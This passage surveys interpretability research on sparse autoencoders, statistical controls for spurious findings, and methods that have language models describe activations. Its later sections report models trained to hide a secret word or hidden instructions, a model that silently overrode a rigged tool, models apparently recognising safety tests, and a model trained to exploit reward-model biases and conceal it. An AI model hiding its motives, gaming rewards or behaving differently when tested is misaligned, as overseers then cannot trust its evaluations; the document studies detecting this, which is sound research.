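The features the SAEs recovered were nearly all common ones, which explains part of the gap between reconstruction and recovery. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, so an SAE can reconstruct a good deal by learning those and ignoring most of the rest. Frequency can't explain the gap in the first version, where all features were equally common. There, the three designs must have found other sets of directions that approximate the same activations. This is possible because a sparse decomposition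 that reconstructs activations well isn't necessarily the only one that does.

The missing rare features are the more worrying result for someone searching for dangerous behaviour. A feature that appears only when a model knowingly gives a false answer about a key would probably be very rare in ordinary text.

The artificial features occurred independently, unlike real ones. Korznikov and colleagues also used SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset whose features form hierarchies and occur together. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the other designs. TopK did best again, but its latents often did not closely match the true directions.

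### Freezing half of the autoencoder

On a real model, Korznikov and colleagues could not count recovered features, so they used a different check. If an SAE gets its scores by learning the model's features, then preventing it from learning part of what it normally learns should lower them a lot. They trained ordinary SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, along with three restricted versions:

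- A *frozen decoder* has random directions that never change. Only the encoder learns, so training can affect when each latent is active but not which direction it adds.
- A *frozen encoder* has random weights that determine what each latent responds to. Training can change the thresholds and the decoder's directions.
- A *soft-frozen decoder* starts with random directions and can move each one slightly, as long as its cosine similarity with the starting direction stays at 0.8 or above.

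These are the average scores for BatchTopK SAEs over three training runs:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |

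The probing columns show how well a classifier recognises a concept, such as a profession or a review's sentiment, from only the one or five latents most closely associated with it. Guessing would score 0.5. On the automated labelling test described earlier, the restricted SAEs scored 0.87 and the fully trained ones scored 0.90.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high scores on standard metrics don't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They attribute the probing result partly to the number of latents, since a few out of tens of thousands will match almost any concept by chance. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* raises a similar doubt, reporting that SAEs fitted to untrained models often score about as well as SAEs fitted to trained ones.

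The conclusion is sound, but the comparison is less damaging to SAEs than it looks from the headline figures, because the closest matches come from different restricted versions. The frozen decoder nearly equals the full SAE at probing with one latent but is much worse at causal editing, while the soft-frozen decoder is close at editing and much worse at probing. Across the layers and models tested, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for one-latent probing, 20 of 30 for causal editing and all 30 for explained variance.

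The restricted SAEs also learn more than the word "frozen" implies. A label describes when a latent is active, which the encoder controls, so a high labelling score is not very surprising for a version with a trained encoder. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder instead, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7.

The soft-frozen decoder has a similar loophole. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any of its random directions starts close enough to a given feature to reach it is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. But this assumes that the direction must end up within the 0.8 limit of the feature. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still have a similarity of 0.6 with something useful, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Raising the limit to 0.95 reduces the possible similarity with something useful to about 0.31. Under that limit, the one-latent probing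 score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the causal editing score from 0.728 to 0.681, so this loophole can't fully explain the scores.

### How far to trust the scores

Causal editing has a different problem, which is that an edit that does nothing still scores about 0.5. The test replaces some of the latents for a word such as "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo". A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. The score averages two parts, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts alone, and an edit that does nothing fails the first completely but passes the second.

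On layer 19 of the same Gemma model, the fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.512, and every restricted version scored between 0.49 and 0.51. In Llama 3 8B, one restricted SAE explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the full version. The test barely separates a good SAE from a useless one at those layers, so similar scores are weak evidence of what either has learned.

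Random variation adds to the uncertainty. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the standard benchmarks five times on the same unchanged SAE to measure how much the scores varied. For one-latent probing, two single scores had to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, but the full SAE and the frozen decoder differed by only 0.029. The threshold for automated labelling was 0.016, so the 0.03 gap there is probably real. These thresholds are only a rough guide, because Chanin used a different SAE and Korznikov and colleagues averaged their probing scores over three runs.

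Two other benchmarks did worse in Chanin's audit. Both measure what happens after removing the latents associated with a concept. When he removed 500 latents at a time, the scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made them worse. He also compared four versions of the Matryoshka design, and only 7 of 34 scores distinguished them with any confidence. The most reliable benchmark used 113 probing datasets instead of the usual five.

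Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves, and Chanin's findings support that reading. Korznikov's group recommends that anyone proposing a new design train the restricted versions alongside it. Beating those versions by a wide margin over several runs is better evidence for a new SAE than a high score alone.

### Feature absorption

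A latent with an accurate label can still be inactive on some examples of the concept it should represent, because other latents represent the concept in those examples instead. This is called feature absorption.

For example, suppose a model represents "a place to keep things" along (1, 0) and "drawer" along (0, 1). A drawer is also a place to keep things, so the word "safe" produces (1, 0) and the word "drawer" produces (1, 1). Here are two possible pairs of decoder directions:

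| Decoder directions | Active latents for "safe" | Active latents for "drawer" | Sum of latent values for "drawer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | first | both | 2 |
| (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | first | second | 1.41 |

Both pairs of latents reconstruct both words, and the first pair matches the features the model uses. But the second pair uses fewer active latents for "drawer", so the sparsity penalty favours it. In that pair, the "drawer" latent has absorbed the more general feature, so the latent for places to keep things is inactive on every instance of "drawer".

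A researcher would have trouble noticing this because the texts that activate the general latent mention safes, cupboards and boxes, so "places to keep things" looks like a good label. The usual test would reveal the problem only if the inactive texts happened to include drawers, which is unlikely if the researcher picks those texts at random. Anyone who used the latent to flag mentions of storage places would miss all the drawers. The same could happen with a latent labelled "deception" that is inactive on one kind of lie.

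Training on more data does not seem to fix absorption. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million tokens, and the smaller amounts often gave better absorption scores than the largest. This makes sense if the sparsity penalty causes absorption, because extra examples don't change which description is sparser.

Matryoshka training addresses the cause more directly. If the general latent belongs to a small group that has to reconstruct "drawer" without the specific latent, staying inactive on drawers increases the training loss. Google DeepMind used this technique for Gemma Scope 2 and says it finds more useful concepts and resolves certain flaws in the first release. But Matryoshka was among the designs that recovered few features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial test.

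### Different latents from a different seed

SAE training begins with random weights, which a computer generates from a number called a seed. If SAEs found the model's real features, changing the seed should hardly matter. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their seeds. With 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the SAEs shared only 30% of their features. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than older designs that use the penalty on latent values, even at the same sparsity. TopK also recovered the most features from Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, so a design that does well on artificial data may still give inconsistent results on a real model.

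Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked more closely at which latents come back. They trained 96 SAEs with different seeds on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they calculated:

reappearance rate = number of other SAEs with a matching latent / 95

Two latents matched if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees. The average reappearance rate was about 75%, and most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. This is far above Paulo and Belrose's 30%, but the two figures come from different models, numbers of latents and matching rules, so neither is a general rate for SAEs.

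The stable and unstable latents had different characteristics:

| | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|
| Reappearance rate | 95% or more | 5% or less |
| Average share of tokens on which they are active | 0.44% | 0.18% |
| Labels that mention a phrase | 32.0% | 4.1% |
| Labels that mention a substring (part of a word) | 11.3% | 38.9% |

Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The test removed more unstable latents because they are active less often. A researcher who reads a single SAE's list of latents therefore sees a mixture of reproducible concepts, which contribute most to the reconstruction and predictions, and rarer patterns that an SAE trained from another seed would probably have divided up differently.

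Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the unstable latents are not just noise. Individually they seldom reappear, but together they cover a similar part of the activation space in each run. Two SAEs could describe the same region using directions rotated relative to each other, just as two maps of a city can have grid lines at different angles. But by one measure, the region's effective size is about 60% of the available dimensions, and even two unrelated regions of that size would overlap considerably. Stronger evidence comes from a classifier they trained to recognise unstable latents from their directions in one SAE, which did about equally well on SAEs with other seeds.

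The amount of training data also affects which latents appear. Ghosh and colleagues found that a BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens of Gemma 2 2B activations reconstructed them about as well as one trained on 500 million, and had similar probing scores. But only 2% of its latents closely matched those of the SAE trained on 500 million tokens, compared with 29% after 50 million tokens. A researcher who stopped training once the scores levelled off would save a lot of time but get largely different latents from those that longer training would produce.

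The results also depend on which activations are selected. Ghosh and colleagues compared random selection with a method that favours activations unlike those already chosen. Random selection gave better reconstructions. The other method gave higher labelling scores in 79% of comparisons, but it shifted the training data towards unusually large activations.

Researchers can compare several runs to find the stable latents, then use them to build a better SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from many runs, removed duplicates and started a new SAE from the ones that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had more stable latents. This method doesn't eliminate absorption, because if the penalty favours a storage latent that is inactive on drawers, every seed may produce that latent with the same gap.

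## How many findings of a broad search are false?

After training an SAE, researchers often search its latents for ones that correlate with a label, such as whether the model's answer was false. Even if every training seed produces the same latents, a search through tens of thousands of them will find many that match the label by chance, and some that match it reliably but reflect nothing the network has learned.

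### Testing 73,728 latents

The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B had 73,728 latents. Suppose a researcher takes 400 texts, labels half of them A and half B at random, and tests whether each latent's activation differs between the two groups. Each test gives a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. The labels mean nothing, but at the usual 5% level each latent still has a 5% chance of passing:

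0.05 × 73,728 ≈ 3,686 false positives

The actual number of false positives could be lower, because some latents are active on very few texts. A latent that is active on only five of the 400 texts can't pass an exact test, even if all five have the same label. But a few hundred false positives would still make a handful of real findings hard to pick out.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests:

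0.05 / 73,728 ≈ 0.0000007

This limits the chance of any false positive in the search to 5%, but it also rejects many real associations of moderate strength. A more lenient approach limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the latents that pass. The Benjamini–Hochberg method ranks latents by p-value and accepts the top k if the last of them has a p-value of at most 0.05 × k / 73,728. For k = 1,000, that limit is about 0.0007. Chance would produce about 50 p-values that low, which is 5% of 1,000.

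Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied another method of controlling the false discovery rate to real latents. Enkhbayar took the 512 most active latents from an SAE on Pythia-70M, a small language model, and tested which of them help to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The method gives each latent a "knockoff", an artificial variable that has the same correlations with the other latents but no connection of its own with the label. A classifier then receives all 1,024 variables, and each latent gets a score:

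W = |weight on the latent| − |weight on its knockoff|

A latent unrelated to sentiment is as likely to have a negative score, meaning its knockoff did better, as a positive one. The number of strongly negative scores is therefore an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are false. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, 129 latents passed, so up to about 13 of them are probably false.

Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, but the test can't show this. If two latents carry the same information, the classifier may put all its weight on one, and the other will then fail the test. The calculation also treats the latents as normally distributed, although an SAE sets many of them to zero on most inputs.

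### Choosing and testing on the same data

Suppose the researcher with the random labels makes no correction, picks the 20 latents most strongly correlated with the label, and reports how well they predict it. With 400 texts, chance correlations are typically about 1/√400 = 0.05. If the latents vary independently and are roughly normally distributed, the largest of 73,728 correlations will be about 0.22, and the top 20 will average about 0.2. A classifier that adds up those 20 latents, reversing the sign of any that correlate negatively with the label, would be right on about 80% of the 400 texts but only 50% of new ones.

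The researcher has to choose the latents on one set of texts and test them on another. If all 400 texts were used to choose the latents, holding some out when fitting the classifier doesn't help, because the held-out texts have already influenced the choice. Using separate texts also makes the correction much milder, since only 20 tests remain and the Bonferroni threshold rises to 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. Enkhbayar reports that the sentiment classifier was 77.4% accurate, but this was measured on the same reviews used to fit it, so the figure doesn't show how well it would do on new ones.

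### The dead salmon

Neuroscientists had the same problem with brain scans. Functional MRI divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, and researchers test each one for a change in signal during a task. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling.

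The researchers compared the signal while the photographs were shown with the signal during rest. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed at a threshold of 0.001, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. Chance alone would produce about eight on average. When they corrected for the number of tests, no voxels passed, even after they raised the permitted error rate from 5% to 25%.

Standard processing averages each voxel with its neighbours, so false positives tend to occur in clusters like this one, which look more convincing than scattered voxels. For this reason, Bennett and colleagues warn against relying on a minimum cluster size in a later article with the same title. They cite a simulation in which a threshold of 0.005 and a minimum of 10 voxels almost always produced significant clusters from random noise. They also found that, in each of the five journals they checked, between 60%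 and 75% of the brain-scan studies published in 2008 had corrected for multiple tests.

### A network that has learned nothing

Méloux and colleagues (2025) reported a similar demonstration with BERT in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. They gave the model random weights, ran 300 film reviews through it and averaged each review's activations over its tokens. They then calculated the principal components at each layer and tested whether each one correlated with the reviews' sentiment. Some correlations were significant at the 5% level. The researchers deliberately didn't correct for multiple tests, and they don't expect the correlations to survive a correction.

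They also trained a probe on the random network's activations, and it predicted the sentiment of held-out reviews better than chance. This result has a different cause. A random network still gives every "excellent" the same starting vector and every "awful" a different one. The later layers scramble these vectors without erasing the difference, so the average over a review still contains information about its words. The probe found real information about sentiment, but that information comes from the review, not from anything BERT learned.

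Correcting for multiple tests removes chance associations that would disappear in new data, but not associations that exist because any network passes on information from its input. Those will persist in new data and look more significant as the sample grows. For example, a search for latents that distinguish notes about a drawer from notes about a safe could succeed in an untrained network because the notes contain different words. To find out whether training made a difference, the researcher has to run the same analysis, with the same labels, on a network with random weights. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks instead keep the network and randomise the labels.

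### Testing against random networks

Méloux and colleagues turn this comparison into a statistical test. The researcher runs the whole analysis on the trained network and on B networks with random weights, and records a score for each, such as a probe's accuracy. The p-value is:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

The trained network was compared with 20 random networks. If it beats all of them, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. If one random network does as well, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095.

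On 1,000 film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, and one random network that happens to score well is enough to make a layer fail this comparison. Averaging activations over a whole review also helps the random networks, because it keeps information about which words appear and discards much of what the trained model might have computed about how those words combine.

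The results were more positive when the researchers probed for parts of speech. The middle layers of the trained BERT beat the random networks, although by a much smaller margin than they beat a simple baseline.

A third experiment used probes on Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The researchers kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers after them, a control that tests what the layers add to the word vectors. The word vectors alone contained some information about location, and the final layers of the trained model contained more than the random layers did. Researchers can also randomise a single block of the network or use a partly trained copy, and each choice tests a different explanation.

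The test works better for a summary score than for individual latents. Correcting for BERT's 12 layers would take at least 239 random networks, since 1/240 is the Bonferroni threshold for 12 tests. Correcting for 73,728 latents would take nearly 1.5 million. A given latent from the trained network may also have no counterpart to compare it with, because an SAE trained on a random network has its own latents.

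Méloux and colleagues consider passing such a test a low bar. They see a deeper problem in the fact that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well, as when either of two duplicate attention heads is enough to produce an answer. An explanation can also succeed only because the method is too flexible, as Sutter and colleagues showed for causal abstraction. Testing on random networks rules out such explanations only if the researcher reports how well the method does on those networks.

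### Autoencoders on untrained language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran the random-weight control on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each:

| Version | Weights and inputs |
|---|---|
| Trained | The ordinary model |
| Re-randomised | Random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix |
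| Re-randomised except embeddings | As above, but with the trained word vectors and output matrix |
| Step 0 | The model's actual weights before training began |
| Noise control | Trained weights, but with a new random vector for a token every time it appears |

They trained SAEs on the residual stream of each version and had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 latents from each SAE. The same model then read texts with some tokens marked, and used the description to judge whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the latent. On Pythia-6.9B, the AUROCs for these judgments overlapped between the trained and random versions and were near chance for the noise control. Measures of reconstruction were also broadly similar for the trained and random versions. On the smallest models, the random versions had lower labelling scores, so the test better distinguished them from the trained versions.

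The noise control suggests that random networks do so well because they give each word a consistent vector, as every version except the control does. An SAE can then learn a latent that is active only on "drawer". Such a latent is easy to describe, and the description predicts its activity accurately even if the network has learned nothing.

Heap and colleagues checked for this by measuring how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens:

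H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

Here pₜ is token t's share of the latent's total activation in the texts that activate it most. A latent active on only one word has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight words has an entropy of 3 bits. Average entropy increased in later layers of the trained models. It tended to be lower in the random versions, whose latents did not become more complex with depth. The trained models had more abstract latents, but the labelling scores did not reflect this difference.

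The sparse structure that SAEs look for can also pass through a random network. Suppose an input vector x is made up of a few active features, so that x = Dz, where z lists the features' strengths and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying x by a random weight matrix W gives:

Wx = (WD)z

The same few features are active with the same strengths, and only their directions have changed. Heap and colleagues also found signs that small random networks with nonlinear steps make their inputs sparser, but did not determine which effect matters more in transformers.

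These results mean that a high average labelling score is not evidence that an SAE has found learned features. Heap and colleagues explicitly leave open the possibility that SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones. They cite earlier research on chess-playing models in which SAEs extracted meaningful structure much better from trained networks. A trained network may still use a latent that also appears in a random one. For example, any language model needs to represent the current word. The control tests whether a finding depends on training, but a researcher still has to test whether the model uses it.

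### Errors that come from the autoencoder

Some false findings come from the way the search tool is trained. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) studied a crosscoder, a kind of SAE that reconstructs the activations of two models at once. The crosscoder had 73,728 latents and compared Gemma 2 2B before and after its training as a chat assistant. Each latent has one value for a given text but two decoder directions, one for each model. If the direction for the original model has a length near zero, the latent seems to represent a concept that exists only in the chat model.

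By this measure, the standard crosscoder found 3,176 chat-only latents, but most were artefacts of its training. The sparsity penalty increases with the length of both directions. If a concept is weaker in the original model, removing that model's direction can reduce the penalty more than it increases the error. The crosscoder can also represent a concept that both models share using one latent for the chat model and other latents for the original.

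To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues calculated how strongly each latent's chat direction had to be scaled to fit each model's activations as well as possible:

ratio = best scale for the original model / best scale for the chat model

If the scales are 0.9 and 1.0, the ratio is 0.9 and the concept is about equally present in both models. A genuinely chat-specific latent should have a ratio close to 0. To identify which of the two errors had occurred, the researchers then applied the same calculation separately to the parts of the activations that the crosscoder had reconstructed and the parts it had missed.

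Correcting for 73,728 tests would not have removed these false findings, because they result from the penalty on the length of the directions and not from chance. A crosscoder trained with BatchTopK, which has no such penalty, largely avoided both errors.

### Structure in the data and structure in the model

Even a perfect description of a trained network's activations might not describe what the network does with them. Suppose a model receives two numbers, x and y, and the points (x, y) in its training data always lie on a complicated curve. The model processes each number separately and never uses the relationship between them. Its activations will still trace a version of the curve, so an SAE could learn latents for different segments of it. These latents would reappear in new data and might have clear labels, but they would describe the data rather than what the model computes from it.

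A network's own computation can also leave unused structure behind. Suppose ten neurons work together to approximate x², and the next layer reads only one weighted sum of their activations:

output = w·a

Here a is the list of ten activations and w is the list of output weights. The output depends only on the component of a along w, so changing a in any of the nine perpendicular directions has no effect. But the activations alone don't identify w. An SAE learns directions that reconstruct all ten activations sparsely, and these need not include w.

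The sparsity penalty can also lead an SAE to learn the wrong concepts, as in feature absorption. If a model uses colour and shape separately, an SAE may still learn latents for red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, because each object then needs one active latent instead of two.

Researchers disagree about how serious this is. Some argue that they can test a latent by changing it and checking whether the model's output changes as expected. This would reveal latents with no effect, such as those for the unused curve. But changing a direction that is merely close to the one the model uses can also change the output, and Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch can work through a normally dormant direction.

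Another reply is that a description can be useful even if it divides concepts differently from the model. A researcher who knows the effects of the latents for red squares and red circles can combine them to study the effect of red. But this defence applies equally well to individual neurons, which represent the activations without error, and researchers turned to SAEs because they wanted a better set of parts. The defence is more convincing when the goal is to detect red squares than when it is to predict how the model will respond to new objects.

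Some proposed solutions give the search more information about what the model does with its activations. In the x² example, the gradient of the output with respect to the ten activations is w, so it identifies the direction that the activations alone could not. Another option is to record several layers together, as some crosscoders do, but a crosscoder would still find the unused curve if it persisted through all of those layers.

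A more radical proposal is to decompose the weights into simple parts without first decomposing the activations. The weights determine everything a network does, so in principle they contain the whole computation and none of the unused structure of the data. But a network has far more weights than activations at any one layer, which makes the search harder. Weights alone also don't show what a computation is about. They might reveal how a classifier separates two groups of inputs, but a researcher would have to look at examples to learn what the groups are.

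Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, take an intermediate approach. They use weights to interpret the latents of existing SAEs without collecting any activations, then test their interpretations by removing latents. They argue that the usual methods wrongly assume every latent has a meaning people could describe, when some may instead have a computational role. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, they found that latents were most involved with attention in the middle layers. Their method can show what a latent connects to, but the latents still come from SAEs trained on activations, so a poor choice of latents would carry over into the analysis.

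## Can a language model describe what activations contain?

After training an SAE, someone still has to work out what each latent represents. A more direct approach, which has developed quickly since late 2025, is to train a language model to take an activation as input and describe it in ordinary sentences. The two main methods are activation oracles and natural language autoencoders. An activation oracle answers a question about an activation, so it is targeted, although the researcher can change the target by typing a different question. A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without needing a question, so it is broad, like an SAE.

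### Asking questions about activations

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built oracles for four models, including Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a layer number, some placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this sentiment positive?" At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation from the model under study, v, to the oracle's own activation, h:

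h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The bars stand for length. If h is (6, 8), which has a length of 10, and v is (0, 2), the result is (6, 8) + 10 × (0, 1) = (6, 18). A v of (0, 200) would give the same result, so the oracle receives the direction of the activation but not its size.

To train the oracle, researchers need activations whose content they already know. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples. About 64,000 were questions about the instructions in a system prompt, and 336,000 were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. The other 600,000 asked the oracle to predict the words just before or after the activations. Researchers can easily make examples of this last kind from any text, but these examples also teach the oracle to recover nearby text.

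The main tests used models trained to hide information. In one, 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B had each learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The researchers recorded activations while each model processed a prompt demanding the word, then asked the oracle what the word was. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, Llama 3.3 70B had learned to follow encoded instructions in its prompt and keep them hidden. The oracle recovered 59% of the instructions, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

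The secret word was only in the weights of the fine-tuned models, and the oracle had not been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model. This is good evidence that an oracle can report information that is not in the prompt. A test with invented biographies gave a weaker result. The researchers taught models facts about 100 fictional people, recorded activations from sentences such as "My name is Maria Silva", and asked the oracle for each person's favourite food, sport and so on. The open models' oracles were right about 14% of the time, up from about 5% without oracle training.

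Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess incorrectly and produce answers even at low confidence. An oracle also doesn't show how it produced an answer, so researchers can't inspect the steps as they could with a linear probe.

### Rebuilding an activation from its description

An oracle can learn only from activations that researchers can already describe. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed this requirement. They work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, and their method uses two more copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, takes an activation h and writes a description z. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average reconstruction error:

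L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The expression is the reconstruction term from an SAE's loss, with a few paragraphs of text in place of the latents. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. A gradient doesn't pass through a choice of words, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning instead, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

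The loss doesn't require the description to be readable or meaningful. In some early runs, the text degenerated into gibberish while the reconstructions kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore added a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the features that a language model would use to predict what came next. They then trained the verbalizer to write each summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce that activation from the summary.

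After the warm start, the autoencoders explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%, so the finished descriptions still leave 20–40% unexplained.

In the warm start, the verbalizer learned from summaries written by a summariser that never received an activation. The summariser was instructed to focus on what a model must be "thinking about", and it guessed this from the text. The verbalizer will tend to write in the same style, so a description that sounds like a thought is not evidence that the model had one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

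### Russian replies to English prompts

The researchers could check the most convincing result without relying on the descriptions. Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

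They then examined five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language long before the model used it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

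An oracle could have answered a question about the user's native language, but nobody had a reason to ask. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also argue that an unprompted mention is stronger evidence, because a question such as "Does the model think the user is Russian?" suggests its own answer.

A second case shows how easily a reader could overinterpret a description. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and a separate method based on SAE latents supported this. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive.

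### Editing the description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the descriptions to test whether they relate to what the model does. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the descriptions suggested that it planned to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers changed references to rabbits into references to mice, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activation. When the change was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the rhymes, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd. Replacing the original activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text did not change the rhyme.

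Since the word "mouse" appeared in the edited text, the edit may just have made the model more likely to write that word. Another experiment avoided this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random vector. But the behaviour was brittle, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model. As with patching along one direction, a successful change doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction.

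### Signs that a model suspects a test

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them and behaves differently as a result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used descriptions to look for suspicions that Opus 4.6 did not write down. They picked 50 random tokens from each of its responses, generated a description for each, and counted the transcript as "aware" if a grading model found a reference to testing in any of the 50. They report the rate for coding sessions inside the company, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, gives the other three:

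| Transcripts | Counted as aware |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| A test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Coding sessions inside the company | 4% |
| Ordinary use of Claude, from users who had opted in | under 1% |

In the destructive-coding test, the model never wrote that it suspected anything. The 4% came from two of 50 sessions, both conversations about designing tests. The rate was above 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected anything.

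One reference to a test in 50 descriptions counts the same as 50 references, so these percentages don't estimate how strongly or how often the model believes it is in a test. The method also misses cases. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the descriptions indicated suspicion of a test less often than the model openly wrote about it.

Nobody can check the model's belief directly, so the researchers changed things that should affect it. They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, and the rate fell or stayed the same on all of them, though several differences were within the noise. This is weak evidence, because a verbalizer that only recognised text typical of a benchmark would give the same result. They also steered the model along a direction built from prompts saying it is being tested. Steering towards this direction raised the rate on all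 six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. This is better evidence because the tasks stayed the same, but it mainly shows that the verbalizer responds to the direction when someone adds it.

### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had built for an auditing exercise. Those researchers had trained it on invented documents claiming that reward models, which score answers during training, have 52 odd preferences, such as one for chocolate in recipes. They had then trained it to exploit most of these preferences and hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to find the motive behind the model's odd behaviour.

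Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably help. When the agents could search the pretraining documents, including the invented ones, searching alone worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

The verbalizer started as a copy of the suspect model, so its weights contained knowledge of the invented documents. A description could mention biased reward models because the activation encoded the idea or because the verbalizer's weights did. Descriptions from an autoencoder for a later layer mentioned the individual preferences but not reward models, which is some evidence that the descriptions depended on the activation. An auditor may not care which explanation is right, since either would expose what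 the suspect model had learned, but the difference matters for determining what the model was representing at a particular moment.

### The right theme with the wrong details

Descriptions often contain false details. For the rabbit couplet, one description quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. For a text about Korean historical records, another named a source that the text did not mention.

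A small reconstruction error doesn't rule out such mistakes. Suppose the average activation is (0, 0), and a note about a key in the drawer produces (5, 1), where the 5 encodes that the text is about where someone keeps a key and the 1 encodes the drawer. For the safe, the second number would be −1. A description that says the key is in the safe leads the reconstructor to (5, −1). The squared error is 4 and the squared distance from the average is 26, so the share of variance explained is:

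1 − 4/26 ≈ 0.85

The description scores 0.85 and gives the wrong location, which is the one thing the researcher wanted to know.

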